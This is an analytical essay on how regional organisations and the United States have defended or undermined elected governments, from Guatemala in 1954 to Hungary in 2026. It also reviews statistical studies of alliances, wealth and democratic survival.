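In April 2007 Turkey's general staff posted a warning on its website against the governing party's candidate for president, Abdullah Gül. Similar pressure had forced out an Islamist prime minister in 1997, but this time the government publicly rebuked the generals, called an early election and won it with 47 per cent of the vote. EU candidacy had helped the government, because reducing the army's power was now part of a programme that many secular and business voters supported. The government was also much stronger than the 1997 coalition, with its own majority and a growing economy, so the reforms only partly explain its success.

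The army's loss of formal power did not make Turkish democracy secure. By 2007 the EU membership talks were already in trouble because of the dispute over Cyprus and French and German doubts about admitting Turkey at all. Prosecutors put hundreds of officers on trial for alleged plots, partly on forged evidence. Some of their replacements joined the attempted coup in 2016. Erdoğan then used the attempt to justify a purge and a much stronger presidency, and neither the army nor the fading hope of EU entry could restrain him.

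### Pevehouse's evidence on joining

The European cases could be unusual, so it helps to look beyond them. Pevehouse did this with an event-history analysis of democracies between 1950 and 1992, which estimates the risk that a democracy breaks down in a given year if it has survived until then. Small differences in that risk add up over time. For example, if joining an organisation cut the risk from a hypothetical 4 per cent a year to 3 per cent, the chance of lasting twenty years would rise from 44 to 54 per cent.

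He found that democracies tended to last longer if they joined regional organisations whose members were mostly democratic. He argues that joining gives people who might attack democracy more to lose, and makes new leaders' promises of reform more believable. But the same pattern could appear if democracies that were already likely to last were also more likely to join. The data also stop in 1992, before the Copenhagen criteria and the eastward enlargement, and before gradual backsliding became the more common way for European democracies to weaken.

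Pevehouse's chapter *Regional organizations and the consolidation of democracy* (2009) checks whether his proposed causes appear in the cases of Greece, Paraguay and Guatemala. The Paraguayan crisis came in April 1996, when General Lino Oviedo refused to give up command of the army. President Juan Carlos Wasmosy considered resigning. Brazil, Argentina and the United States backed him at once, and Paraguay's neighbours made clear that the country could lose its place in Mercosur, their common market. Oviedo gave up his command, and Mercosur later added a democracy clause to its rules. This is close to a textbook case of a threatened loss of trade making a general back down, although Paraguayans also protested in the streets and parts of the armed forces stayed loyal.

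In May 1993 Guatemala's president, Jorge Serrano, staged a self-coup by suspending the constitution and the legislature, but he was out of office within about a week. The secretary-general of the Organization of American States (OAS) flew in to warn Serrano's supporters of isolation, which Pevehouse found many junior officers feared. Poast and Urpelainen (2015), in *How International Organizations Support Democratization*, object that the United States was cutting aid and threatening Guatemala's trade preferences at the same time. They are right that the influence of the OAS cannot be separated from Washington's in this case. Their objection matters less for the broader outside-support explanation, since both were outsiders.

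Turkey is both a fourth case for Pevehouse and his counter-example, since democracy broke down there in 1980 and returned within a few years. Its existing ties to NATO, the Council of Europe and the Community had not stopped the generals from taking power. If an organisation's main effect comes from joining and meeting the conditions for entry, long-standing membership would offer less protection. The Turkish reforms after 1999, when EU membership was again a prospect, fit that explanation.

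### Surviving and becoming secure

Poast and Urpelainen's more important criticism is that Pevehouse mixes two questions: whether an organisation helps a fragile democracy survive another year, and whether it helps make the country one where nobody seriously considers a coup any more. Political scientists call the second change consolidation. Nobody can observe it directly, because a democracy that has survived by luck looks the same as a consolidated one until it fails.

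Their model assumes that a share c of democracies is consolidated and safe, and that the rest are exposed to some yearly risk. The share of democracies still alive after t years is then

c + (1 − c) × S(t)

where S(t) is the chance that an unconsolidated one lasts that long. Suppose half are consolidated and the others face a 5 per cent risk each year. After twenty years 68 per cent will have survived. If an organisation raises the consolidated share to 60 per cent, survival rises to 74 per cent. If it lowers the yearly risk to 4 per cent instead, survival rises to 72. After sixty years the two differ more clearly, at 62 and 54 per cent, but few datasets run that long.

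Poast and Urpelainen applied the model to 79 countries between 1965 and 2001, with 34 breakdowns, and counted how many international organisations each country had joined since becoming democratic. Countries that had joined more were more likely to be consolidated, especially after military rule. Membership had no detectable effect on the risk of breakdown in democracies that were not yet consolidated. They attribute this to the routine nature of most organisations' work. Of 654 OAS projects between 1992 and 2010, only 31 aimed at preventing political crises, and most of the rest involved tasks such as training civil servants or improving elections. Such work can make democracy more satisfactory over time but will not stop a coup.

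The result on consolidation suggests that organisations can help remove the danger for good, which is encouraging for defenders of European membership. But memberships accumulate, so democracies that last will tend to have more of them. Poast and Urpelainen reply that democracies join fastest in their first years, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. They also corrected for selection and found that countries seemed to join when their prospects were worse, whereas the usual worry is that countries with better prospects join. That may be true of organisations that admit almost anyone, but the EU chooses its members much more carefully.

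Their failure to find an effect of membership is not strong evidence that there is none, because nothing in the main model predicted breakdown reliably, not even wealth or past military rule. The count also treats joining the European Community like joining any other body, and they accept that EU membership, or the prospect of it, might be unusually effective. Only 9 per cent of the country-years that followed military rule are European, while more than half are South American, so the finding on former military regimes reflects countries like Argentina more than countries like Greece.

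### Elected governments that weakened checks in Hungary and Poland

Hungary joined the EU in 2004, and Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won a two-thirds majority in parliament in 2010. *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary* (Hispán, 2026), a report for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, describes how Fidesz used that majority over 16 years to change the constitution, redesign the electoral system and fill the constitutional court, the prosecution service and the media regulator with people it chose. Fidesz also put many of its policies into laws that only another two-thirds majority could change. The two-thirds requirement was meant to force parties to compromise, but it let Fidesz restrict what later governments could do. Soldiers had no part in this, and Fidesz could defend nearly every step as legal.

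Poland's Law and Justice party never had such a majority, so it broke the rules more openly. After winning in 2015, it refused to seat judges whom the previous parliament had lawfully elected to the constitutional court. It then gave politicians control over the body that nominates other judges. The Commission started the Article 7 procedure against Poland in December 2017, and the European Parliament did the same against Hungary in September 2018. Each government promised to veto sanctions on the other, and neither case reached a vote on suspending rights. Daily News Hungary describes the Hungarian procedure as largely stalled for years.

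The EU could get around the veto by withholding money. A law that took effect in 2021 lets member governments freeze funds by a weighted majority if weak courts or corruption put the EU budget at risk. At the end of 2022 they suspended €6.3 billion for Hungary, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Hungary meets EU rule-of-law parameters* (2026). The Commission also withheld pandemic recovery money from both countries. But €6.3 billion spread over a seven-year budget was only about half a per cent of Hungary's national income each year, and Orbán could bargain to recover some of the money he lost. Hispán notes that Hungary repeatedly delayed EU sanctions on Russia and aid to Ukraine, which need unanimous support.

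Voters removed both governments. In Poland, Donald Tusk's coalition won in October 2023, and the Commission released the money and closed the Article 7 case the following spring. It based both decisions mainly on the new government's plans, because a president allied with Law and Justice could veto the laws needed to repair the courts.

In Hungary's election of 12 April 2026, Péter Magyar's new party, Tisza, won 53.2 per cent of the vote and 141 of the 199 seats, according to Political Capital's *Hungarian Citizen Election Report* (2026). Fidesz won 38.6 per cent and 52 seats. Turnout was a record 79.56 per cent, and Orbán gave up power peacefully. The electoral system that had inflated Fidesz's majorities now inflated Tisza's. Hispán found that voters had a real choice but the parties did not compete on equal terms, because Fidesz had used public money and a friendly media to campaign.

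EU funding resumed within months. In May, Magyar agreed on reforms with Commission president Ursula von der Leyen. On 13 October the member governments lifted the 2022 measures, as Euronews' *EU ends anti-corruption funding curbs on Hungary, freeing €4.2bn* (2026) reports. By November the Commission considered Hungary to have met all but one of the conditions for a further €10 billion, according to Euronews' *Commission partially clears Hungary’s €10bn cash on rule of law* (2026). After members of the European Parliament visited Budapest, Freund (2026) agreed in *Ungarn erfüllt Bedingungen für Freigabe von EU-Milliarden* that the reforms largely meet the conditions, but wanted to see how they work in practice.

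The Article 7 case is still open. Magyar had hoped to end it by November, but Euronews' *Socialists put brakes on Hungary's bid to end EU rule-of-law scrutiny* (2026) reports that Socialists in the European Parliament are slowing its closure. Tisza can now change the constitution alone, as Fidesz could, which is a reason for caution. *Hungary’s parliamentary elections*, a summary of Hispán's findings by the Council of Europe's assembly (PACE), warns the new government against replacing one kind of majority rule with another.

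It's hard to say how much EU pressure contributed to Orbán's defeat. Hispán points to inflation, falling living standards, poor public services and a scandal over a presidential pardon. The frozen money probably made the economic problems somewhat worse, and Magyar could promise to get it released. That would fit Pevehouse's view that outside organisations work by giving domestic politicians something to use. But after 2010 Fidesz won three more elections, the last in April 2022, when the Commission was already holding back Hungary's recovery money.

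### Whether international bodies make executives too strong

International organisations may be partly to blame. Meyerrose, in *Eroding Democracy from the Outside In*, argues that states strengthen their own prime ministers and presidents when they hand decisions to such bodies. Executives negotiate abroad, often with little supervision, and parliament can hardly change what they agree. Parties have fewer policies to disagree about, so they lose their connection to voters. A leader who later wants to weaken the courts faces a parliament and parties that are out of practice at challenging the executive.

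Meyerrose tests this on 81 countries that were already democracies when the Cold War ended. She measures how much authority each international organisation has and how many policy areas it covers, then counts how many of the powerful ones each country belongs to. Countries that belonged to more of the powerful ones were more likely to backslide, and their executives were stronger relative to other institutions. The theory applies much more to the EU, which covers the widest range of policy areas of any organisation in the data, than to NATO, whose range is well below average. Meyerrose accepts that international organisations help countries become democratic.

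One objection to Meyerrose's argument is that Denmark and Ireland have handed the EU much the same powers as Hungary without a comparable loss of checks. Meyerrose could answer that delegation only raises the risk, and raises it most where parties are young, but then weak parties explain much of the loss. Another objection is that Venezuela and Turkey weakened checks more than Hungary did, with far less delegation. Fidesz also relied mainly on Hungary's own rules, which allowed a two-thirds majority to change the constitution, and on an electoral system that gave one party two-thirds of the seats. The EU's courts and reports also gave Polish judges something to appeal to when their government put pressure on them.

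The political scientist R. Daniel Kelemen blames the EU for different reasons. He argues that its subsidies paid for Orbán's system, that unhappy citizens could easily leave for other member states, and that party allies in the European Parliament protected Fidesz. Fidesz sat with the centre-right European People's Party until 2021. The group now wants the scrutiny of Hungary's new government to end, according to its *End Article 7 proceedings against Hungary*. Kelemen's account fits the timing of the EU's response better than Meyerrose's, because the money and party protection lasted for most of the years when Fidesz was taking control. Both could be right, since Meyerrose explains why the executive was strong and Kelemen explains why nobody stopped it.

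### Power seized from within office

European membership conditions were designed for countries where the danger came from outside the elected government. In Spain, Greece and Turkey, they supported ministers who wanted the army to obey them. An obedient army offers no protection when the threat comes from the government itself, and making officers more responsive to the government can even help a leader stay in power illegally. Soldiers still need to recognize unlawful orders and be willing to refuse them, and EU membership does little to test whether they would do either.

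A leader in office can also use the EU's procedures. He keeps his vote and his veto, and his officials supply much of the information others use to judge him. Article 7 proceedings against Hungary began eight years after Fidesz's victory, and member governments first froze money under the 2021 law more than twelve years after it. A leader who could secure his position in one year would have done so before either step was taken.

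Serrano's failure in Guatemala suggests that outsiders can do more against an open, sudden self-coup. There, they knew what had happened and when, and the courts and army had not yet accepted it. The EU had neither advantage in Hungary, but voters could still remove the government. If a leader cancelled the next election or controlled its result, the EU could keep freezing money, but losing it could no longer help the opposition defeat him at the polls.

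## When did the United States defend elected governments, and when did it help to bring them down?

The EU could only withhold money, votes or membership from a government that broke its rules. The United States could also send aircraft, arm a country's officers or secretly pay its opposition. It used these means to protect some elected governments and to help overthrow others.

### The Philippines in December 1989

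On 1 December 1989 rebel soldiers under Lieutenant Colonel Gregorio Honasan seized Villamor air base in Manila and a nearby naval station. Their aircraft bombed the palace of President Corazon Aquino, who asked for American air support. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Malta Summit*, President George Bush approved it about seven hours after the news reached Washington, while he was flying to meet Mikhail Gorbachev. American fighters from Clark Air Base then patrolled over the places the rebels had seized. Bush wrote to Congress that no rebel aircraft tried to take off and no American aircraft fired (The American Presidency Project, *Letter to the Speaker of the House of Representatives and the President*).

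The Heritage Foundation's *America's Message to Cory Aquino* argues that the 1989 coup would have succeeded without the American jets, which grounded the rebel aircraft and let loyal troops take the initiative. This is plausible but hard to prove. When Honasan had attempted an earlier coup, in August 1987, the American embassy warned the plotters to back down and urged the Philippine commander to react aggressively, but no American forces took part, according to the CIA's *Coup Attempts in the Philippines* (1989). That coup failed anyway. In 1989, however, the plotters had elite marines and rangers and targeted airfields first, so American air cover removed the advantage they had planned to rely on.

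The White House spokesman, Fitzwater (1989), said in *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on United States Military Assistance* that the aid would let an elected government restore order, and that Bush also wanted to protect Americans, about 106,000 of whom lived around Manila. The United States also had large bases at Clark and Subic Bay, under an agreement due to expire in 1991. A month before the coup attempt, Fisher (1989) complained in *What Bush Should Tell Cory Aquino* that Aquino had not made clear her position on the bases' future. But the bases do not explain why Washington preferred her to the rebels, who had accused her of being soft on communism and were unlikely to expel American forces. The Philippine Senate forced them out in 1991 by rejecting a new treaty.

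Washington had been far more tolerant of Ferdinand Marcos, Aquino's predecessor. In 1972, near the end of his last permitted term as elected president, Marcos declared martial law and began to rule by decree. The Nixon administration did not protest publicly and kept sending military aid.

### Warnings to Brazil's armed forces in 2022

*How U.S. Pressure Helped Save Brazil's Democracy* (Stuenkel, 2024) describes an American campaign, begun in 2021, to persuade Brazil's armed forces to accept the result of the October 2022 election. President Jair Bolsonaro, a former army captain, had given more than 6,000 officers jobs in the government and state companies, and many would lose them if Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva won. Officials from the White House, the Pentagon and the CIA told Brazilians that overturning the election would isolate their country and reduce military cooperation. Brasil Wire's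 *Damage Control* (2022) reports that the CIA's director visited Bolsonaro and his military allies in July 2021, and that American government sources later said the agency had told Bolsonaro not to interfere with the election.

Some of the help was practical. Two former American ambassadors worked with a Brazilian colleague to obtain scarce Taiwanese chips for the voting machines, so that technical failures would not give Bolsonaro an excuse to reject the count. President Joe Biden congratulated Lula within hours of the result.

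There is some evidence that the officers listened. Three days after the vote, Hamilton Mourão, a retired general and Bolsonaro's vice-president, wrote that a coup would put Brazil in a difficult position internationally. Luís Roberto Barroso, a former head of the electoral court, later said he had asked the American chargé d'affaires for public statements of support. Silva's *How U.S. Influence Backfired in Brazil* quotes him as saying the statements had some effect, because Brazilian officers dislike quarrelling with the country that trains and equips them.

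But Mourão was trying to calm Bolsonaro's supporters, so he may have chosen the argument he thought would work best. American officials also had reasons to claim credit. Marin (2023) argues in *The not-so-discreet US campaign to pressure Brazil's foreign policy* that press reports of the campaign served Washington's interest in influencing Lula. According to later testimony, the military commanders were also divided, with the heads of the army and air force refusing to support Bolsonaro's plan and the head of the navy offering his troops. Stuenkel also credits the broad coalition behind Lula, though he thinks American pressure was probably decisive.

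Lula had often antagonised the United States, and Bolsonaro had campaigned as its friend. Biden's help for Lula is therefore evidence against the view that Washington defends only elected politicians it likes. But helping Lula carried little risk, because he was unlikely to take Brazil into a hostile alliance. Biden also had reason to distrust Bolsonaro, who had repeated Donald Trump's false claims about the 2020 American election.

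### Guatemala in 1954

Jacobo Árbenz became Guatemala's president in 1951 after winning an election. About 2 per cent of the population controlled more than 72 per cent of the arable land. His reform of June 1952 allowed the state to redistribute idle land on estates larger than 223 acres. The state compensated owners with 25-year bonds, based on the land value they had declared for tax. The United Fruit Company, an American firm with huge landholdings, stood to lose the most. Guatemala's small Communist party had helped Árbenz draft the law.

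The CIA had begun planning against him before the reform. In 1952 it tried to send weapons to an exiled officer, Carlos Castillo Armas, but the State Department stopped the shipment by refusing an export licence. The Eisenhower administration revived the idea in August 1953, with a budget of $3 million. The U.S. Department of State's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952-1954. Guatemala* (2003) contains many of the records. The department had left the CIA's role out of an earlier volume, and in a press release the U.S. Department of State (2003) admitted that this left the history incomplete.

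The CIA trained about 85 of Castillo Armas's men in Nicaragua and used a secret radio station to frighten Guatemalan officials. It also invented reports of Soviet weapons arriving by submarine and arranged to plant a cache as evidence. In May 1954 a ship arrived with 2,000 tons of real Czech weapons, which were stronger evidence that the Soviet bloc was arming Guatemala.

The invasion went badly. Castillo Armas had about 480 men, and the CIA estimated that the Guatemalan army had 7,000. Police in El Salvador arrested one group of rebels before it reached the border. At the town of Gualán, a garrison of 30 soldiers defeated 122 rebels, and police and dock workers drove off another force at Puerto Barrios. Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, told President Eisenhower that the rebels had almost no chance without more aircraft and about a 20 per cent chance with them, and Eisenhower sent two fighter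 planes.

Árbenz fell because his own officers would not fight. The Foreign Service Journal (2004) describes their fear that the United States would invade if the rebels failed, which made removing their president look safer than defending him. The officers facing Castillo Armas told Árbenz that the army would march on the capital unless he stepped down, and he resigned on 27 June. By Powell and Thyne's definition, the exiles' attack was an invasion, but this ultimatum from inside the army was a coup. American officials then told the officers that his successor was also unacceptable, and rebel aircraft bombed the capital until the army gave way. Castillo Armas soon headed the government.

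Historians disagree about how much United Fruit's lobbying mattered. A few weeks before the coup, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles said that the problem of communism would remain even if the company received "a gold piece for every banana", according to The Foreign Service Journal. This is weak evidence, because he would have said it whatever his motive. But the Justice Department filed an antitrust suit against United Fruit within days of Árbenz's fall, which it probably would not have done if the company had been directing policy.

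American officials seem to have sincerely believed that Guatemala could become a Soviet ally, but the evidence was thin. After the coup, a CIA team searched more than 500,000 captured documents for proof of Moscow's control. It found very few damaging ones, though its sources said that officials had destroyed or removed the worst. Soviet leaders had been unwilling to give Árbenz more than one shipment of old weapons.

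### Brazil in 1964 and Chile in 1973

Washington encouraged the Brazilian officers who overthrew President João Goulart in 1964. On 31 March President Lyndon Johnson told his aides to take "every step that we can" (Kornbluh, 2004, *Brazil Marks 40th Anniversary of Military Coup*). Ambassador Lincoln Gordon had asked for weapons for the plotters and acknowledged secret American support for street protests. According to the National Security Archive, Johnson also authorised supplies of arms and fuel, and combat troops if the officers met strong resistance. The officers won before they needed any of this. Brown University notes that Johnson recognised the new government immediately, and that Gordon denied taking part in the coup. Inter Press Service (2004) reports the defence that the military support was only a contingency plan in case Brazil fell into civil war and one side needed help, but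 that side was the one trying to overthrow the president.

In Chile the United States tried to stop Salvador Allende, a Marxist, from taking office after he won the election of 1970. The CIA encouraged officers who wanted to kidnap the army's commander, General René Schneider, because he insisted on respecting the constitution, and Schneider died in a kidnapping attempt. The United States then restricted credit to Chile and secretly financed Allende's opponents, while continuing to aid the armed forces. A Senate committee found in 1975 that the CIA had stayed in contact with officers who were plotting, but it found no hard evidence of direct American help with the coup of September 1973. Henry Kissinger had told President Nixon five days after the coup that the United States "didn't do it" but had "helped them."

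### South Korea in 1980 and 1987

The United States could also change its conduct within a single country. After South Korea's intelligence chief murdered the dictator Park Chung-hee in October 1979, President Choi Kyu-hah promised a new constitution and elections. On 12 December General Chun Doo-hwan arrested the chief of staff and took control of the army. His allies moved front-line troops to Seoul without informing the American general who had operational control of them. The American ambassador, William Gleysteen, called the takeover "a coup in all but name". The Americans protested to Chun, but they did not encourage other Korean officers who asked about removing him.

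In May 1980 Chun extended martial law to the whole country and arrested leading politicians. The people of Gwangju rose up after paratroopers attacked protesters. White House officials decided that restoring order came first and pressure for political reform could come later, and the United States accepted the use of a regular army division to retake the city. About 200 people died, by official counts. President Reagan received Chun in Washington in February 1981, after Chun spared opposition leader Kim Dae-jung's life.

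An electoral college that Park had created had chosen Choi, so his government was not fully elected. But it was a civilian government that had promised free elections, and the United States accepted its removal. American officials feared that North Korea would take advantage of disorder, and that South Korea would become another Iran, where a hostile regime had replaced an American ally the year before.

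In June 1987 Chun again prepared to use the army against mass protests. This time Ambassador James Lilley brought him a letter from Reagan urging restraint and warned that martial law would endanger the alliance. Chun cancelled the deployment the same day. Ten days later his chosen successor, Roh Tae-woo, accepted direct presidential elections. Roh won because the opposition split its vote. The warning may have been decisive, but Chun also had to consider the size of the crowds, doubts among his own officers and the 1988 Seoul Olympics.

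The Americans acted differently in 1987 because repression now looked more dangerous to the alliance than an election did. South Koreans were much richer than in 1980, many middle-class people had joined the protests, and the main opposition leaders were not communists. Washington had also seen the Philippines replace its dictator, Ferdinand Marcos, in 1986 and remain an ally. A weaker external threat does not explain the change, because North Korea was still dangerous. Its agents blew up a South Korean airliner in November 1987.

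### What the allies planned for a Communist victory in Italy

Italy, a founder of NATO, is a better test of whether the United States would protect any elected government or only those it found acceptable. Communists and Socialists ran together in the election of April 1948. In March, the National Security Council paper NSC 1/3 proposed that, if the Communists gained control of the government legally, the United States should partially mobilise its forces and give military and financial help to an anti-communist underground.

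George Kennan, the State Department's head of policy planning, suggested that Italy might do better to ban the Communist party before the vote, even at the risk of civil war. His colleagues rejected the idea. Instead, the United States secretly funded the Christian Democrats and their allies, and publicly warned that Marshall aid would stop if the Communists won. The Christian Democrats received 48.5 per cent of the vote and the left-wing list 31 per cent, so Washington never had to decide whether to carry out the plan.

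By 1976 Italy's Communist party was criticising Moscow, said it accepted NATO membership, and had a real chance of entering government. Before the June election, a British Foreign Office planning paper included support for a coup among the West's options but described it as unrealistic, partly because the Communists' strength in the trade unions could make the struggle long and bloody. The party won 34.4 per cent of the vote, its best result ever, but came second. The West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, then revealed that his government and those of the United States, Britain and France had agreed to refuse Italy loans if Communists joined its cabinet.

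The 1948 paper recommended arming people against an elected Italian government. In 1976 the allies preferred financial pressure, and that year's paper objected to a coup largely on practical grounds. Neither paper proves that the allies would have helped to overthrow an elected Italian government, because planners often write down options that their governments would never choose. But Italian voters could not assume that American support would continue however they voted.

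In France, Communists did join the government in 1981, when François Mitterrand gave them four ministries. The Reagan administration publicly objected, but relations soon improved because Mitterrand took a firm line on the Soviet Union and supported new American missiles in Europe. Washington cared less about the Communist ministers than about whether France remained a reliable ally.

### What decided American conduct

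Fear that a rival would gain an ally explains these cases better than wealth does. By the usual historical estimates, Chile in 1973 was richer per head than Italy in 1948, and the Philippines in 1989 was not much richer than Guatemala in 1954. The United States treated Chile and Guatemala as possible gains for Moscow, but it did not see Aquino or Lula that way. In South Korea it worried more that a change of government might bring disorder, and it supported democracy once repression seemed likely to cause more disorder than elections would.

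Where the democratic centre was strong, Washington could support it instead of a general. In Italy the Christian Democrats were popular enough to win, so secret money and open threats seemed sufficient. But a strong centre did not protect democracy if it lost elections. In Chile the CIA had paid for more than half of the Christian Democrats' winning presidential campaign in 1964, and when their candidate lost in 1970, it turned to the army. Wealth may have mattered indirectly, by making societies harder for soldiers to control, as the British expected Italy to be.

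*Covert Action, Hidden Influence* (Sydor-Estable, 2011), a student research paper on coups between 1946 and 2002, offers some statistical support for the idea that alignment mattered. Longer arms relationships with the United States generally went with more coup attempts and more successful coups in countries not aligned with Washington, but had no detectable effect in aligned countries. This fits the Chilean case, though the association alone does not prove that American contacts caused the coups.

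The cases of harm all come from the Cold War, while the clearest cases of defence come from its last months or later. Fear of a rival could explain this timing, but so could a growing concern for democracy in Washington. An earlier case supports the first explanation. In the early 1960s, the United States backed Venezuela's elected president, Rómulo Betancourt, a firm anti-communist, against plotters on both left and right. This suggests that even then it would defend elected leaders it did not fear losing to Moscow.

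### How much Washington controlled

Others argue that American officials mostly reacted to events they did not control. *Regime Change in the Aegean after the Second World War* (Gürsoy 2008) concludes that domestic politics was crucial in Greece and Turkey, while outsiders changed what officers and politicians expected to gain or lose. Gleysteen took a similar view of South Korea, where he thought the United States was deeply entangled but had little influence.

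This argument is persuasive for Chile and for Brazil in 1964, where officers had their own reasons to act and enough soldiers to do so. It is much less persuasive for Guatemala, because Castillo Armas had only 480 men and could not have won if the army had not feared an American invasion. The same caution applies to cases where the United States defended elected governments, since Aquino had loyal troops and Brazil's army commander refused to join Bolsonaro. American support probably mattered most where officers were divided and the undecided ones cared how Washington would react. That would explain how the United States could encourage a coup in Brazil in 1964 and discourage one there in 2022.

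## What do statistical studies find about alliances, foreign troops and the survival of democracy?

Greece, Guatemala and the Philippines are well known because officers acted there, so these cases cannot show how often foreign support kept officers elsewhere from attempting a coup. Statistical studies are better suited to that question because they also count the years without coup attempts. Their main problem is the selection effect. If alliances mostly admit stable countries, members will have fewer coups than outsiders even if membership has no effect.

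Suppose twenty countries have a coup risk of 0.1 per cent a year and twenty others a risk of 4 per cent. An alliance that has no effect on coups admits eighteen of the safe countries and two of the risky ones. The average risk is then 0.49 per cent inside the alliance and 3.6 per cent outside it, so membership appears to cut the risk by a factor of seven.

Governments seem to take coup-proofing into account when they choose allies. *Preventing Coups and Seeking Allies* (McWard and Yoon 2024) found that non-democratic rulers who practised it were less likely to form alliances when their potential allies faced serious threats from abroad, because it had left their armies less able to help. Some of the states most worried about coups were therefore missing from alliances to begin with.

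That finding concerns dictatorships, though, and selection can also bias results in the opposite direction. NATO admitted Greece and Turkey because they bordered the Soviet bloc, even though their armies were active in politics. The United States often sends troops, weapons and instructors to governments in trouble. Foreign support can look harmful because it goes to countries that were already at risk.

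### How researchers try to correct for selection

The simplest correction is to compare countries with similar incomes, histories of coups and other measurable traits. This does not correct for traits that nobody has measured, such as what cadets learn to think of politicians.

Studies with country fixed effects compare each country with itself over time. For example, they compare Spain inside an alliance with Spain before it joined, rather than with Mali. This controls for traits that stay the same throughout, but not for traits that change at the same time as membership. Spain joined NATO in 1982, just as its governments were bringing the army under control. Researchers usually add year effects to remove shocks that hit every country at once.

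Fixed effects also reveal little about countries whose politics never changed. Norway was a democracy before it joined NATO in 1949 and remained one afterwards, so the data cannot show an improvement, even if the alliance prevented a threat to Norwegian democracy.

Before-and-after comparisons are more convincing when they include similar countries that did not join. If coups fall from four to one in the countries that joined and from four to two in those that stayed out, the comparison suggests that membership prevented one coup, not three. This assumes that, without membership, coups would have fallen by the same number in both groups.

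CEPA's *NATO Has Nurtured Europe’s Better Self* makes a before-and-after argument without a comparison group. Its main evidence is that the Central and Eastern European countries that later joined NATO had nine successful coups between 1918 and 1939, or roughly 4 or 5 per cent a year for each country. The improvement since then is large, but by the time these countries joined, they were much richer than before the war, and decades of communist rule had changed their armies. The 1990s are a better baseline because the countries were independent, fairly poor and mostly outside NATO, and they had no successful coups then either. They may have been behaving well in order to join NATO, but they were also trying to join the EU at the time.

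The most ambitious correction is to use an instrument, something that changes the suspected cause and can affect the outcome only through that cause. A lottery for NATO membership would be ideal, but there has never been one. It is hard to think of a substitute, because the reasons for admitting a country may also be reasons to protect it.

Researchers have had more success with instruments for wealth. *Democracy, Development, and the International System* (Boix 2011) uses four. One predicts a country's income from the income of its trading partners, since a country tends to grow when they do. But Western European countries traded mainly with other rich democracies, often their allies, and these partners might have protected democracy directly. Some of the effect attributed to wealth would then be the effect of outside support. This instrument is also the weakest of the four, and with year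 effects included, its estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The other three, two of which use each country's relative income in 1850, suggest more clearly that wealth promotes democracy.

### How great powers treat their clients

In Boix's theory, wealth and outside support both matter. As a country develops, the rich have less to fear from democracy. Higher taxes hurt them less, and inequality tends to fall, so poorer voters demand less redistribution. Wealth also shifts from land to capital, which its owners can move abroad if taxes rise. The rich therefore have less reason to bear the burdens of a dictatorship.

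Great powers can change this balance by helping one side in the smaller states that depend on them. An authoritarian hegemon without rivals supports dictators because they often owe it their positions and because it fears that a democracy next door would encourage its own opposition. After 1815 the Holy Alliance of conservative monarchies put down liberal revolts across Europe, from Naples in 1821 to Hungary in 1849.

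A democratic hegemon's voters prefer democracy abroad, but a free election in a client state may bring in a party that wants to leave the alliance. In a poor country with a small middle class, democracy may also give way to revolution. If the hegemon has no serious rival, it can accept these risks, because a revolutionary government has no other great power to join. If democratic and authoritarian powers lead opposing blocs, the hegemon might lose an ally whenever a client state's government changes, so Boix expects it to support dictators in poor client states and democrats in richer ones.

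He thinks this explains why the United States backed dictators in much of Latin America and South Asia during the Cold War, but favoured democracy in southern Europe in the late 1970s and in South Korea and Taiwan in the late 1980s. South Korea fits particularly well, since American policy there changed between 1980 and 1987 as the country grew richer. Chile fits less well because it was not especially poor in 1973.

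Boix expects great powers to leave their clients' constitutions alone when each alliance contains both democracies and dictatorships. After republican France allied itself with tsarist Russia in the 1890s, for example, neither could campaign against the other's form of government without insulting its main ally.

### What Boix found

Boix tested the theory on sovereign states between 1820 and 2000, mostly at ten-year intervals. He rescaled the Polity index of democracy to run from 0 to 1 and estimated how well a country's income predicted its score ten years later, controlling for its earlier score and for country and year effects. To isolate breakdowns, he used the lower of each interval's starting and ending scores, which registers only declines. A positive coefficient in the last column below therefore means fewer or smaller declines.

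| International order | Years | Effect of income on transitions to democracy | Effect of income against breakdowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian hegemony | 1800–1848 | −0.012 | −0.027 |
| Alliances that cut across regime type | 1849–1917 | 0.039 | 0.024 |
| Polarised order | 1933–1990 | 0.043 | 0.055 |
| Democratic order | 1918–1932 and 1991–2000 | 0.096 | 0.060 |

Wealth protected existing democracies about as well in the polarised order (a coefficient of 0.055 on the logarithm of income) as in the democratic order (0.060). In the democratic order, doubling income adds about 0.04 to the breakdown measure ten years later, or just under one point on the original scale from −10 to 10. Wealth did much less to help dictatorships become democracies, which Boix attributes to great powers blocking the change.

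The estimates are too imprecise to show that the protection was equal. The difference between 0.055 and 0.060 has a standard error of 0.020. Taking 0.060 as given, the 95 per cent confidence interval means wealth could have been anywhere from a quarter to one and a half times as protective in the polarised order as outside it. When Boix divides countries into just democracies and non-democracies, the estimates are further apart, at 0.069 and 0.094, but chance could still explain the difference.

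This result supports the domestic explanation less than it seems, because rich democracies had a democratic great power on their side in both kinds of order. During the Cold War, nearly all of them could count on American help or at least American goodwill. The only period in Boix's data without an active democratic great power in Europe ended in 1848, when hardly any democracies existed. We can therefore learn almost nothing from that period's coefficient of −0.027 about how a rich democracy such as Denmark would do in a similar world today.

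Boix's data also cover only five periods with different international orders. Every country lives under the same order in a given year, so including more countries does not increase the number of periods to compare. Anything else that differed between those periods, such as decolonisation, could produce the same pattern.

He did test one such alternative, that countries copy their neighbours. A higher share of democracies on a continent made transitions to democracy more likely but had no effect on democratic breakdowns. Allowing for this share reduced the apparent effect of two of the orders on transitions by about a third.

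### What happened to American allies

Boix also examined military alliances with each great power. Alliances with the United States were associated with fewer democratic breakdowns (a coefficient of 0.074), but a separate term for alliances during the Cold War was −0.120, leaving a total of −0.046 for that period. Taken literally, an American alliance made democracy slightly less secure during the Cold War and more secure afterwards. Boix sees this as evidence that a democratic hegemon behaves worse when it has a dangerous rival.

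The Cold War total could easily be zero, since its uncertainty depends on how the errors in the two estimates are related, which Boix does not report. The positive figure comes mainly from the 1990s, a single interval in the ten-year data. The coefficients also average across allies as different as Norway and Argentina, and the negative Cold War term probably reflects Latin America more than NATO.

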